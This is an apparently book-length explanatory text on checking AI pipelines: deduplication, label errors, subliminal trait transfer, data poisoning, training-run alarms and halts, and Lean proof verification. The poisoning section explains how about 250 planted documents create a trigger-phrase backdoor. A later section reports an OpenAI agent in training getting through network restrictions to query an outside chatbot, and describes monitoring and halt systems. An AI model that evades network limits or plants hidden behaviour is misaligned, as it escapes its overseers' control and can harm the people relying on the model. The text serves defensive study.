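Duplication in training data can be a sign of quality as well as a fault. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model whose web collection started at 252.6 billion documents, gives the usual reasons for removing copies. A model learns more per token without them, and repeating a document more than a handful of times soon stops helping. The report also cites evidence that widely copied documents tend to be slightly better. The Olmo team therefore removed exact copies first and aimed for a final collection in which any repetition was concentrated in the best material.

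The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI developer Reflection checked 245 billion web pages for duplicates. To find exact copies, its software turned each page's text into a short code that was the same whenever the text was the same. Removing these copies left 97 billion documents. To find near-copies, the software split each document into overlapping runs of tokens, condensed these into a signature, and grouped documents with similar signatures. It then compared pairs within each group by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other.

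Later stages removed much more. These are the amounts of text left after each stage, excluding text in other languages, which Reflection processed separately.

| Stage | Tokens left (trillions) |
| --- | --- |
| Sorting documents by subject | 111.0 |
| Removing near-copies | 52.7 |
| Filtering by simple rules | 19.5 |
| Filtering by trained classifiers | 9.7 |

Because 91% of the text is removed, wrongly discarding good documents matters as much as keeping bad ones. Reflection applied a standard set of web-text rules to the mathematics, code and science documents it had decided to keep, and found that the rules would have discarded 80% to 88% of the tokens. Many teams apply similar rules near the start of their pipelines. The discarded documents never reach anyone, so a team notices these errors only if it checks what was removed.

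Reflection's software proposed many candidate rules and measured how much each would improve the average quality of the remaining text. The team then inspected what the leading candidates would remove and keep, and sometimes adjusted a threshold or chose a lower-ranked rule. There were far too many documents to read, so people inspected the rules instead.

The small classifiers at the last stage learned to reproduce the judgments of a larger, stronger language model, which had assessed several hundred thousand documents using instructions that people wrote. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a similar method for a family of Portuguese language models, in which a language model graded 700,000 documents for educational quality and toxicity. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) first applies filters for malicious sites, language, repetition and sensitive content, then scores the remaining data for factual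 accuracy, coherence and several other qualities.

These judgments vary widely between classifiers. Reflection tested two widely used open classifiers and its own on a small set of documents that people had labelled good or bad. The open ones scored 0.65 and 0.52, and Reflection's scored 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The set was deliberately difficult, including well-written text on taboo subjects, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages. Reflection also ran a more convincing test, in which it trained models on the text that each classifier preferred. On general web text, training with the better-known open classifier would have needed about 35% more computation to match the results from Reflection's own.

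Some checks in the same pipeline are almost certainly better than a person. Reflection used a model to transcribe scanned documents, and on blurry or blank pages it sometimes got stuck repeating itself. A detector that measures repetition caught 92% of these pages, and 99.3% of the severe cases, while flagging only 0.06% of clean pages. Based on those figures, roughly one page in 200 had the fault. In Wolfe's experiments, people missed 30% of targets that were twice as common as that. Judged against the five conditions for self-stopping, the detector's job is easy because everybody agrees that a page of repeated lines is bad, repetition is easy to measure, and dropping a page does almost no harm.

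Reflection's software also removed any training document that contained at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in any test item, because a model that has already seen the answers will score too high. The team then compiled the whole training set into a fixed file, in the order training would use, with every stretch of text traceable to its source document. A separate program checked the sources, proportions and token counts before training began, which is as close to Shingo's ideal as anything in a current AI pipeline.

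### Wrong labels

Much training data comes with labels, the answers that a model should learn to give. Suppose the insurer also wants a model that sorts claims into collisions and thefts, and trains it on labels that handlers typed in over the years. Some of these labels are wrong but as well-formed as the correct ones.

Confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set out in *Confident Learning* (2019), looks for labels that a model confidently disagrees with. It works as follows:

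1. Split the data into, say, five parts. Train a model on four of them and have it predict the fifth, then rotate until every file has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. Each prediction gives a probability for every class.
2. Set a threshold for each class. This is the average probability that the model gives to the class, taken over all the files that carry its label.
3. Count a file as a confident disagreement if its probability for another class reaches that class's threshold. If a file reaches more than one threshold, the class with the highest probability wins.

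Here is an invented example with eight files.

| File | Label | Probability of collision | Probability of theft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Collision | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Collision | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Collision | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 4 | Collision | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 5 | Theft | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 6 | Theft | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | Theft | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 8 | Theft | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The threshold for collision is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, which is 0.75. For theft it is the average of 0.80, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.40, which is 0.60. File 4 is labeled "collision", but confident learning flags it because its theft probability of 0.70 is above the theft threshold. It does not flag file 8, which is labeled "theft", because the file's collision probability of 0.60 is below the collision threshold. A cruder method that only checked which label was more probable would flag file 8.

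The counts also give an estimate of the overall error rate. Among the files labelled as collisions, the confident prediction matches the label for three and differs for one. Among those labelled as thefts, it matches for two and differs for none, while files 7 and 8 reach no threshold. The method scales each group's counts up to the group's full size, which gives an estimate of one wrong label in eight.

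In the best-known application of the method, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) ran it on ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. They then showed each flagged item to five online workers, using a random sample of the flagged items for the two largest sets. The workers said whether the item matched the original label, the label the model predicted, both or neither. The original label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

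On average, 51% of the flagged items were real errors. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten sets, and about 6% in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. These are lower bounds because nobody checked the items that the method had passed. The work needed both software and people, since about half the flags were false, but flagging often cut the number of items that people had to check by 90% or more.

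The share of flags that marked real errors varied widely. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, only 54 of 275 flags (20%) were right. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that 92% to 97% were right on versions of CIFAR-10 with far more wrong labels. Much of the difference probably comes from how rare faults are, as with the insurer's 1,000 summaries.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

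Confident learning checks labels using a model trained on those same labels. This works if the mistakes are scattered, because the model learns the majority pattern and the wrong labels differ from it. It fails if people made the same mistake consistently, because the model learns that mistake as the correct pattern.

RVL-CDIP, a standard test for software that classifies scanned pages, contains 400,000 documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven student volunteers spent about two years reviewing every label by hand. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong, including 31% of those in the "letter" category. Of the mislabeled "letters" that they could assign to a better category, 84% were memos.

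Larson and Leach found that a model trained on such labels becomes confident in the wrong ones, so confident learning is a poor guide to the error rate. For example, several hundred pages say only that the image is not available online, and most of them are labeled "advertisement". The test set has 54 of these pages, and all 45 classifiers that the researchers trained on the original labels classified every one as an advertisement, so a check that relies on one of these models would approve the label.

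People did better here, but they needed clear definitions of the categories. The original data set had none, so the researchers read 16,000 pages and wrote definitions before the review began. They kept revising them as the volunteers ran into cases the definitions didn't settle. Even so, agreement between reviewers on a sample of 1,500 pages was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good but still leaves many pages on which careful reviewers disagree.

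Reading every page also showed that the researchers' earlier estimate of the error rate, based on 1,000 pages per category, was about 0.9 percentage points too low. They suggest that people notice some errors only after seeing a great many pages. Press releases, for example, appeared in two categories, and it took a long time to see which one had more of them. The difference is small, though, and few organisations would spend two years to correct it.

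Newer work tries to get the same understanding from language models. *Adjudicator* (2025) has language-model agents debate suspicious labels using a database of facts, on the grounds that confident learning struggles with subtle differences in meaning and errors that take outside knowledge to spot. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) combines language-model judges with human relabeling for tasks such as deciding which side of an argument a writer is on.

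A rough calculation from Larson and Leach's results suggests that a language model used to check labels would flag more correct labels than wrong ones. They asked four language models to categorize the test pages from their text, without any training on the data set. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, agreed with the original labels 74% of the time under its best prompt. If the researchers had used it to flag every label it disagreed with, it would have flagged 26% of them. Since only around 11% of the labels were wrong, fewer than half of the flags could have been right. Stronger models now exist and would probably do better, but someone would still have to decide whether a press release counts as a news article.

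### Traits that pass through clean data

All of the checks so far work only if a person or program can recognise bad data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a case where neither could, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) summarise the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and a "student" model trains on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then says "cat" more often than before training.

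Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also with Qwen, a smaller open model. A preference for cats is harmless, but a model with a harmful tendency could transmit it through data that passes every filter.

Later experiments used stricter filters. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) used fixed rules to search the teacher's output for references to the trait, then had GPT-4.1 look for any that remained. The trait still passed to the student in all eight new tasks. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used ordinary sentences that a teacher had paraphrased. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the sentences were unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 when they contradicted the preference.

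Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It depended on LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original model fixed and training a small add-on. The effect weakened or vanished when the add-on was the wrong size, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one case, the model chose "wolf" about 9% of the time before training. After training, it chose "wolf" 50% of the time with the opening instruction used in training, but only 13% of the time with no opening instruction. The researchers could not examine how OpenAI trains customers' models, so the original GPT results may have a different explanation.

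Transfer between different models is even less certain. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to achieve it, but a later group succeeded using ordinary text instead of numbers. It also found that a trait, once passed to a first student, faded only slowly as each student taught the next.

The insurer faces the greatest risk if it uses a model to write artificial claim summaries and then trains a close relative of that model on them with LoRA, which is a cheap and common approach. Because the effect depends on the wording of the opening instruction, it is less likely to matter in practice, but a tester who words that instruction differently from the training data might miss it.

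A human reader would almost certainly have done no better than the filters, because a list of numbers contains nothing a reader could notice. Checking where the data came from is more promising. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording the origin of each item and testing the model that produced it for unwanted traits. Detection in the data itself may also become possible. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents a method that identified and blocked the transfer without harming the student model's performance. But *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, does not reliably filter out the transfer.

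### Documents planted on purpose

An attacker may also plant bad data, which is known as poisoning. One aim is to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears and then does something the attacker wants. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large model, that would be a very large amount of text, so the model's size seemed to offer some protection.

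Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models of four sizes from scratch and tried to create a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish. The largest models had about 20 times as many parameters as the smallest and trained on proportionally more clean text. Planting 100 documents in the training text did not create the backdoor, but planting 250 did at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

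Souly and colleagues tested only a simple behaviour, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that makes a model safe and helpful, though in a related experiment further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. They also put the documents straight into the training set, so the study doesn't show how many a quality filter would have removed.

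Someone who opened a poisoned document would probably have noticed the gibberish. But if clean documents were about as long as poisoned ones, only about 1.6 in every million were poisoned. The chance that a random sample of *n* documents includes at least one poisoned document is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the share that are poisoned. To have a 95% chance of coming across one, a person would need to read about 1.9 million documents, which would take around 17 years of full-time work at a minute per document.

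An automatic filter can examine every document, so it has the advantage over human readers as long as someone knows what to look for. A careful attacker would make the documents look ordinary. Souly and colleagues also cite research in which a model learned particular responses that never appeared in its training data. In that case, neither a filter searching for the bad response nor a human reader would find it.

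Human inspection is more practical for small data sets. Souly and colleagues gave finished models extra training on as few as 1,000 clean examples, and found that an attack's success there also depended on the number of planted examples rather than their share. Suppose an attacker needed 250 examples to corrupt the insurer's set of 5,000. One in 20 would be bad, and a person reading one a minute would come across about three in the first hour. Reading the whole set would take around 83 hours, which is feasible, and the reader would also find mislabelled thefts and garbled summaries.

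## Halting a training run and deciding what an alarm should do

A training run resembles weaving more closely than any other stage of an AI pipeline, because it is one continuous process in which every step builds on the last. A fault that nobody notices can spoil everything after it. The run is also too big for people to watch, so software has to do it. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, trained for three months on 9,600 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic.

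### What the software watches

The main measurement is the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. It normally falls slowly with small wobbles, so a sudden jump, or loss spike, suggests that something has gone wrong. The software also tracks the gradient, a list of numbers that determines how much each of the model's parameters will change at the next step. If the gradient is suddenly very large, the next step could undo a lot of learning.

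Invalid numbers are the easiest sign to recognise. A calculation with no valid answer, such as zero divided by zero, produces a value called NaN, for "not a number". Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so a single one can quickly spread through the whole model. The software also monitors the hardware, including chip temperature, network traffic and how much of the chips' capacity the run is using.

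When a training run goes wrong, the usual response is to stop it, load a checkpoint, skip or replace any suspect data, and resume. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and everything else needed to continue training it. The loom had no equivalent, since stopping it prevented further damage but did not restore the cloth already spoiled.

When Google trained PaLM, a language model it announced in 2022, the loss spiked about 20 times at irregular intervals. Each time, engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches of data around it, and the loss did not spike at that point again. When they trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, there was no spike, so the spikes seem to have come from the combination of those batches and the model's exact state at that moment, rather than from bad data alone. A person reading the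 batches would probably have found nothing wrong, but a simple check on the loss detected the problem without anyone knowing the cause.

Most interruptions have more mundane causes. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs for 54 days. Wan and colleagues cite Meta's figure of one interruption every 2.78 hours, which comes to about 466 over the whole run. Failing hardware caused most of them.

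None of these measurements can detect training data that is wrong but consistent. For example, a model trained on memos labelled as letters can still have a normal loss.

### Automatic recovery at ByteDance

ByteDance's ByteRobust system treats a fivefold rise in the loss or gradient, or any NaN, as a sign of a fault. It also queries every machine at intervals of seconds. It detects an operating system crash in about 2 seconds, a lost GPU in 10 and a failed network switch in 60. Without these inspections, the software would typically wait about 10 minutes for a timeout.

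Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. Roughly 72% were failures with an error message or code that pointed towards the source. Another 17% were deliberate stops by engineers to change code or data. In the remaining 11%, the run hung, slowed down or produced a NaN with no clear sign of why.

ByteRobust's response depends on how clearly the alarm identifies the source:

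1. If the alarm points to one machine, the system removes that machine and restarts on a spare.
2. If the source is unclear, it suspends the run and tests the chips and the network.
3. If the tests find nothing, it assumes that the fault was temporary and restarts.
4. If the run fails again, it returns to an earlier version of the training code.
5. If that fails too, it reruns a smaller version of the job on groups of machines to find the faulty one.

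Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, immediately removing a machine resolved 33% of failures, a plain restart 23%, and reverting to earlier code 9%. The last resort resolved 1%. The three-month run had 175 incidents, about two a day, but still spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

A plain restart gets the run going again but skips jidoka's fourth step, removing the cause. Removing suspect machines works better in this respect. In one case, a run hung during an evaluation, and the software replaced the six machines involved with spares and continued the run. Engineers tested the six for several days and found that two had defective chips. The investigation did not delay the run, and removing the machines preserved the evidence that Harada worried about losing.

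In Wan and colleagues' comparison, a GPU memory error took 10 seconds to resolve on average, but a NaN took 71 minutes. A NaN can come from bad data, a programming mistake or a chip that computes wrongly, and the symptom is the same in each case.

### Chips that compute wrongly without an error signal

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware returns a wrong result without crashing or signaling an error, so the only evidence is in the computed values. The machines in a large run combine their gradients at every step, so one wrong gradient can affect the whole model.

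*TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such an event could affect a training run at Gemini's scale every one to two weeks. Some of these errors fade as training continues, while others bias later steps and do lasting damage. The error that causes the largest immediate deviation isn't necessarily the most harmful, so an alarm based only on the size of a jump may stop the run for an error that would have faded and miss one that lasts.

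Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied the effects of silent data corruption under controlled conditions. Some faults produced NaNs or short spikes in the loss and gradient, and some left the model's parameters permanently different from what they should have been. The researchers built a detector that looks for potentially harmful changes to the model and recomputes the latest step when it finds one. This worked well, and repeating one step uses about as little extra compute as a stop can. But their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by commercial standards.

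The most dependable way to find a faulty chip is to give it a calculation with a known answer. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared healthy machines with ones that a company's monitoring had flagged as faulty. Both ran the same training computation, so any difference had to come from the hardware. ByteRobust has a similar test, in which every machine runs one training step on fixed data and the results must match to the last bit, a complete specification that most checks in an AI pipeline lack.

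A machine can still pass a test like this if its defect appears only under certain conditions. Wan and colleagues report that Nvidia's own diagnostic tool has a catch rate of only 70%, and that one faulty chip took more than eight hours of stress testing to find. As a last resort, ByteRobust therefore recreates the original job as closely as possible.

The method needs only two rounds. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. In the first round, the system splits them into six groups of four consecutive numbers and runs the job on each group. The group with machines 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. In the second round, the system groups machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. This works if only one machine is faulty and the fault shows up in both rounds. ByteDance says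 the first condition usually holds, but it cannot guarantee the second.

### Stopping a model that is acting

Later training often uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks, sometimes with software tools, and receives a score for the result. During this training, the model can do harm outside the run while the loss and the hardware look normal, so someone must be able to cut off its output quickly.

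On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training got through a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

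OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how a monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, raises an alert or pauses the job. To stop a job, the monitor sends its identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. The refusal can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores recent permissions briefly instead of checking every request afresh.

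If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses requests by default. A job therefore needs permission to continue, much as the Type G loom needed tension in every warp thread. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news account, adds that the stop works even if researchers haven't built one into their own programs. An internal safety advisory group can review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

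The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor triggers the halt, so the rule for deciding to halt matters at least as much as the speed of the halt itself. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described such a rule for the most serious alerts. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If staff had followed that rule in September, the run would have ended about two hours earlier.

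### Choosing a response

An alarm can stop everything, set one item aside, restore an earlier version or only warn someone. The right choice depends partly on how far the fault extends. If one of the insurer's summaries is garbled, the software can hold that summary and let the others through. If every summary has had wrong dates since Monday's update, restoring the previous version makes more sense. OpenAI chose the broadest response after the September incident. According to 日本時事新聞, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated the cause and added two independent network blocks.

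Toyota's assembly lines use a compromise called the fixed-position stop. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Automatic Line Stop* explains that when a worker notices a problem and pulls a cord, the line keeps moving to the end of the current work cycle and stops there only if nobody has solved the problem. If a cycle lasts 60 seconds and the worker pulls the cord after 20, the team leader has 40 seconds to solve the problem before the line stops. Harada told Smalley that the leader either repairs the part within one cycle or tags it for repair off the line later.

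This is more than a warning because the line stops unless someone acts. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works the same way, except that people have to carry out the pause. ByteRobust also delays non-urgent changes to the training code until the next failure, when the run has to stop anyway, or until a time limit such as 24 hours.

A simple rule covers the choice between stopping and running on. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *L* the cost of running on with a real fault, and *S* the cost of stopping, then stop when

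*p* × *L* > *S*.

Suppose a company rents 9,600 GPUs at $2.50 per GPU-hour, so its training run costs $24,000 an hour. A restart takes 10 minutes. The company saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, so a stop also loses 15 minutes of work on average. Each stop therefore wastes 25 minutes, which costs $10,000. If there were a real fault and nobody stopped the run, the company would waste a little over four hours, or $100,000.

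Suppose 27% of alarms are real, as in the insurer's check on 1,000 summaries. Continuing the run after an alarm would then cost $27,000 on average, more than the $10,000 cost of stopping, so the company should stop. The two options cost the same when 10% of alarms are real. If only 3.5% were real, as they were once the insurer's model had improved, continuing would cost $3,500 on average, so the company should not stop.

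A fixed-position stop adds a third choice. Suppose an engineer can always find out within 30 minutes whether the alarm is real, and the damage builds up steadily at $24,000 an hour. If the alarm is false, the run continues and the company loses nothing. If it is real, the delay costs the company $12,000 and the stop costs another $10,000.

| Response | Average cost if 3.5% of alarms are real | If 27% are real | If 60% are real |
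| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop at once | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Investigate for 30 minutes, then stop if real | $770 | $5,940 | $13,200 |
| Run on | $3,500 | $27,000 | $60,000 |

When 27% of alarms are real, investigating before stopping the run is the cheapest option. Stopping immediately becomes cheaper when more than about 45% are real. These figures leave out the engineer's time, which would matter if alarms were frequent.

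They also depend on the damage building up steadily. A corrupted training run mostly wastes computing time, but an agent with internet access might do all its harm in the first minute. In that case, a 30-minute wait after a real alarm would be too long to prevent any of the harm.

Restarting can cause problems too. OpenAI reported an outage of about 30 minutes that began when a protective circuit breaker was released. While the breaker had paused some of the scheduling, other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. The changes then all took effect at once and took several of the programs that run the models out of service. Anyone who designs an automatic stop should also test the restart.

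Making stops cheaper is often the best way to improve the choice. ByteRobust can save a checkpoint at every step while slowing training by less than 1%, and it keeps spare machines ready. It recovers from a CUDA error, a common type of GPU failure, in 93 seconds on average. At the invented prices, a 93-second stop costs $620, so stopping would be worthwhile even if only 1% of alarms were real.

### Alarms that people stop answering

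Large systems produce false alarms even when each check is very accurate. ByteDance's 9,600-GPU run used 1,200 machines. If software inspects each machine every 10 seconds, it makes about 10 million inspections a day, and a false-alarm rate of one in a million produces about 10 false alarms. If each one stopped the run at a cost of $10,000, they would waste about $100,000 a day, or about a sixth of the run's daily cost.

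An engineer in that position will soon want to raise the threshold or switch the check off. Ignoring the alarms may even be sensible by the stopping rule, if few enough of them are real. But an engineer used to dismissing alarms will probably dismiss the real ones too. Naveed and colleagues' finding that excessive alerts numb engineers is consistent with this, though it doesn't establish how quickly it happens. If people act on only half of its alarms, a check that catches 90% of errors is no more useful than one that catches 45% and is always acted on.

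Stopping a run also often affects different people than the fault would. A research team with a deadline loses half a day, while a faulty model may harm customers months later. The Lean Enterprise Institute describes a similar problem at mass producers, which try to keep their lines running to make full use of their equipment, even when known defects recur. This is a good reason to put the stop outside the researchers' own programs, as OpenAI has done.

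Waiting for confirmation removes many false alarms. ByteRobust raises an alarm about a network switch only after the switch has failed to respond twice in a row, because such faults often clear up by themselves. This delays the alarm by an extra 30 seconds. If false alarms were independent, requiring two in a row would cut a rate of one in a million to one in a trillion. In practice they tend to cluster, so the improvement is smaller.

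A second, more thorough check can do the same job. OpenAI's monitoring starts with fast detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every token, which pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers. In the insurer's example, a second check that kept 90% of the 18 real alarms and dismissed 80% of the 49 false ones would leave about 16 real alarms and 10 false ones. The share of alarms that are real would rise from 27% to 62%, but the overall catch rate would fall from 90% to 81%.

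Some false alarms do so little harm that they are acceptable. When ByteRobust can't tell which machine has made a run hang, it may remove a whole group of eight, although usually only one or two are faulty. Removing the other six or seven is a false alarm, but they make up less than 1% of the total and no engineer has to respond. Diagnostic tests can also cause problems. Wan and colleagues traced one slowdown to a test that had removed a setting controlling the chips' speed.

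Harada acknowledged to Smalley that nobody wants to keep stopping a machine, but argued that problems stay hidden if it never stops. A team that keeps getting the same alarm should therefore look for the cause before changing the threshold. It should also record whether each alarm turned out to be real, because the stopping rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*.

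## Checking outputs with tests, rules and proof checkers

Some checks are exact, meaning they compare an output with a written specification and give the same result every time. They differ in how much of the specification they cover. A proof checker can confirm a complete mathematical statement for every possible case. A format rule checks one point about each output, such as whether a date exists. A software test runs a program on only a few chosen inputs.

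### A proof that nobody had read

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. At one line a second, a person working full time would need more than two years to read it. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

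They could do this because finding a proof and checking it are separate jobs, as lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe. A person, a program or an AI searches for a proof by any means and produces a proof term, which records the full argument. A small program called the kernel then checks that term, regardless of how the argument was found. Every step must follow by the rules of logic from the axioms or from something the kernel has already accepted, so the kernel rejects a proof with even one bad step.

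People used to write formal proofs by hand. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to write a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof before they had a readable version. Rubinstein's working guide of 22 November runs to 265 pages and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Mathematicians want to understand the argument for its own sake, but they didn't have to understand it to know that the theorem is true.

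Proof checking is probably the check on AI outputs that comes closest to Toyoda's broken-thread detector. Everybody agrees on what a valid step is, the kernel examines every step, and holding back a proof does little harm. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a proof in September 2026 because Lean had not finished checking it.

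### The statement still needs a reader

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the statement says what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3,

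*a*^*n* + *b*^*n* ≠ *c*^*n*.

But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

People would notice that mistake quickly, since no proof of a false statement should pass. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone corrected the example to cover only positive numbers, but also limited *n* to multiples of 4. The statement would then be true, and an argument that Fermat found would prove it. Lean would accept the proof with no sign that most of the theorem was missing.

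People can make a similar mistake when they hear that a paper "is checked in Lean" and assume that all of it was checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that the code for about 38 of those doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper settles a question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything.

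The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough to read: if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. Experts had already vetted this statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. People therefore had to vet only the statement and the definitions behind it, while software checked the 17 million lines of code.

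The definitions are sometimes the hard part. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false. That is decent evidence, but it offers less protection against a statement that is too weak.

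A Lean proof doesn't show that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a written argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They show that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not match its written one. The theorem is still proved, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it.

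### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026 a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel and a week-old version of the main independent checker both accepted it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the two programs had different bugs and that the false proof exploited both. The developers had a fix for the kernel bug an hour after receiving a report of it.

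They then added more checkers. One, described in de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent and the software it runs on works properly. It checked the whole Riemann proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

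Sutherland's records also include stops that weren't caused by a fault. An older release of the same checker couldn't check the proof because it didn't support one construction in it. Another checker hit its default step limit on five of the 175,187 files and passed them once the limit was raised. An automated response to an exact check should therefore distinguish between an output found to be wrong and one the checker couldn't assess.

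Some people worried that an AI asked for a difficult proof might look for a bug in the checker instead. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), written by the developer of the verified checker, calls that concern theoretical. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try it without being told to. Lean's language reference still puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends writing the statement separately, in an environment that the proof's author cannot touch, and comparing the proof with it afterwards.

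### Format rules

Nobody can write a formal statement of what makes a claim summary good, so the insurer can only check parts of the summary. The easiest part to check is the format. If the model fills in a record with fields for the claim number, the date and each amount, a short program can check it in the same way as a training record, for example by rejecting an accident date of 31 February.

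Some software prevents malformed records altogether. A model writes one token at a time, and the software allows only tokens that keep the record valid, much as General Motors' welding machine would not weld without a nut. But if a date is required and the file doesn't contain one, the model still has to write something and may invent a date. If the field also accepts "unknown", the model doesn't have to supply a date.

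A rule can also compare the content with the source. Suppose a claim file lists a £2,800 repair bill and a £300 excess (the part the customer pays). The insurer's rule requires every amount in the summary to appear in the file.

| The summary gives | Correct? | Result of the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair £2,800, excess £300 | Yes | Passed |
| Repair £8,200, excess £300 | No | Flagged |
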